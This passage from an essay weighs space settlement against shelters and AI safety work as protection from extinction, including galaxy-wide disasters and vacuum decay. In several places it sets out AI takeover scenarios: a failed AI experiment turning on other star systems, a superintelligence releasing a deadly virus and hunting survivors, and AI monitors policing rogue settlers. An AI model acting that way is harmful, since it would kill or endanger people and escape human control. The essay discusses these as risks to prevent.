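In June 2025 Stone expected destruction to beat defence in the end, pointing out that nuclear weapons could destroy in an hour a country that took thousands of years to build. Lukas Finnveden replied that an advanced civilisation could probably spot and destroy hostile self-replicating machines before they grew strong. Like Millidge, he thought defence was more likely to have the advantage. In a later post, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone also came to expect defence to have the advantage, though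 by an uncertain margin. That considerably weakens the argument as it applies to hostile AI, but not as it applies to vacuum decay, which nobody could defend against.

Finnveden also questioned how likely vacuum decay is. Stone had used a survey to put the chance that it is possible at 50 per cent, but according to Finnveden, the respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden disagreed, since physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kg, but nobody could make one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg.

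The disasters on Stone's list would not require moving any stars. Self-replicating machines would draw their power from each system they reached, and vacuum decay would spread by itself. They would therefore avoid the energy problem facing the galaxy-destroying weapon that Ćirković had earlier dismissed. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy.

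The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of disaster never falls. If it instead halved every century as people learned, the 1,000 settlements would have a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in the first century and about 5 per cent in the second, and the total would never exceed 18 per cent, however long they lasted. Stone replies that a civilisation that wanted to last for ever would need absolute security, and could never be sure of having it.

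The 63 per cent figure also assumes that a galaxy-wide disaster is physically possible. Michael St Jules, also commenting on the post, compared the problem to flipping a coin that may have heads on both sides, in which case no number of flips will produce tails. Likewise, if physics rules out a galaxy-wide disaster, a billion settlements are as safe from it as one. In the later post, Stone put the chance that such disasters are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the day. On those odds, the 63 per cent falls to between 13 and 44 per cent.

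Stone now describes the actors who would make a disaster inevitable as powerful, divergent and abundant, and thinks removing any one of these features would reduce the danger. Settlements without enough energy to start a disaster would not be powerful in this sense. Settlements that all held the same values or ran the same AI would not be divergent, though a shared AI would expose them all to any flaw it had. Ord suggests settlements with little technology, or machines that gather energy at stars where nobody lives.

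These are weak arguments against a first settlement at Proxima, because the danger comes from the thousands of settlements that might follow. Under assumptions like Stone's, a single settlement with a one-in-a-million yearly risk adds only 0.1 per cent over 1,000 years.

### Do more settlements mean more chances to build a hostile AI?

Garrett sees an advantage in developing AI in many places. Different planets could serve as test beds, and if one lost control of its AI, the others could learn from its mistake. Stone draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because the AI from a failed experiment could turn on everyone else, and settlers at other stars would learn of the failure only years later.

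Neither view follows from the number of planets alone. A ship whose crew cannot make computer chips adds no new attempt to build a superintelligence, while several companies on Earth are already trying to build one. Ord similarly doubts that doubling the population of a well-governed star system would double the chance of a disaster there, but he thinks that doubling the number of independently governed systems might.

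Several readers thought that people would prevent the danger. Some expected them to use AI monitors much like Forethought's nightwatchmen, while others expected superintelligence to arrive before starflight, leaving rogue settlers little time to get beyond control. These replies work only if the superintelligence at home is safe. If it is, Stone's problem looks manageable, but people also no longer need a refuge from that superintelligence. If the superintelligence at home is unsafe, one more hostile AI at another star would make little difference to anyone except the settlers there.

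A short calculation shows when settlement reduces the danger from AI overall. Let a be the chance that AI destroys humanity in the Solar System, t the chance that a self-sufficient settlement exists by then, and k the chance that it survives what follows. Let e be the chance that, if AI at home stays safe, the settlements themselves start a disaster that kills everyone. Settlement lowers the risk of extinction if

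a × t × k > (1 − a) × e

Suppose a and k are both 10 per cent. If the settlement has a 50 per cent chance of being ready in time, it helps as long as e is below about 0.56 per cent, and a single settlement at Stone's rate stays well below that limit over 1,000 years. If it has only a 1 per cent chance of being ready, the limit drops to about 0.011 per cent, and the same settlement does more harm than good. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the protection that settlement gives against other disasters, but they show that the result depends heavily on timing, the weakest point of settlement as a safeguard.

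### Safe AI first

Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern a civilisation spread over many stars. Stone suggests that AI alignment is the most useful work at present, and considers detailed plans for the Galaxy premature because a well-aligned superintelligence would replace them with better ones. Garrett calls for strict international regulation of AI and faster progress towards living on several planets. But he says regulation may be impossible because governments have different priorities, some would cheat, and the technology moves faster than the rules.

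Economists have a theory of why societies might get safer as they grow richer. Thorstad describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the risk of extinction is

δ × C^ε / H^β

Here C is what people consume, H is what they produce to keep themselves safe, and the other symbols are constants. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and researchers into safety. Risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he doubts that it fits AI, where the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety that benefits everyone. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people bears only about 5 per cent of the loss from a global disaster, so it has much less reason to act than the world as a whole.

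Nobody can count on AI safety work to succeed, but it has two advantages over building starships. Researchers are already doing it, and success would protect people wherever they lived, including on any ship that left later. Garrett also expects AI to be an important tool for reaching other planets, so safe AI would probably speed up settlement.

### Shelters on Earth

A shelter protects people from a disaster that passes. Ćirković accepts that refuges, food stores and banks of data and DNA could help humanity survive natural and man-made catastrophes. He argues that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several, and that many of these measures would work better in space. That last claim seems doubtful for the next few centuries, because a bunker on Earth has gravity and a nearby supply of air and water, and builders can reach it by road. As Stone notes, almost none of the disasters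 that threaten one planet would leave the Earth less habitable than Mars.

How much a shelter would help against AI depends on how the AI causes harm. Garrett describes automated weapons that escalate a conflict into nuclear war, and a superintelligence that releases a deadly virus. People in a sealed shelter could survive either event. The war might destroy the machines too, but the AI that released the virus would still be there, with all the time it needed to find the survivors. A settlement at Proxima would at least be safe from accidental harm by an AI that had no interest in people.

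| Option | Helps against | Does little against | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety work | Misaligned AI, wherever people live | Disasters in which AI plays no part | Under way, but it must succeed before superintelligence arrives |
| Shelters on Earth | War, plague, famine and many asteroid strikes | An AI that remains and wants the planet | Probably within years |
| Mars | Disasters confined to the Earth | An AI that can overrun the Earth | A century or more |
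| Proxima | Most disasters in the Solar System | An AI that sends machines or signals | About 2672, for a 0.01c ship leaving on the median forecast date |

The date for Mars is based on an estimate, cited by Gottlieb, that settlers would need at least 100 years to build a colony able to feed a million people. Gottlieb says that the case for settlement doesn't require anyone to start now, and that people might do better to wait until they have more wisdom and better engines. But if they live in an unusually dangerous period, they have less time to wait.

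Waiting to build interstellar settlements would add little risk from natural disasters. Ćirković gives the traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction is about one in 100 million per year, so a delay of 1,000 years would add a risk of about one in 100,000. Ord's estimate for all natural causes would put the added risk at about one in 1,000. Both figures are far below most estimates of the danger from AI this century.

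Another of Ćirković's reasons not to wait is that aliens might take the Galaxy first. Stone agrees that the case for expanding quickly is stronger if aliens exist. But a delay of a few centuries would seldom decide a race that could last millions of years.

Stone also points out that a crew who left on a slow ship before people had made AI safe could still get help later. A faster ship could catch up with them, just as a hostile machine could, and offer whatever protection people at home had since developed.
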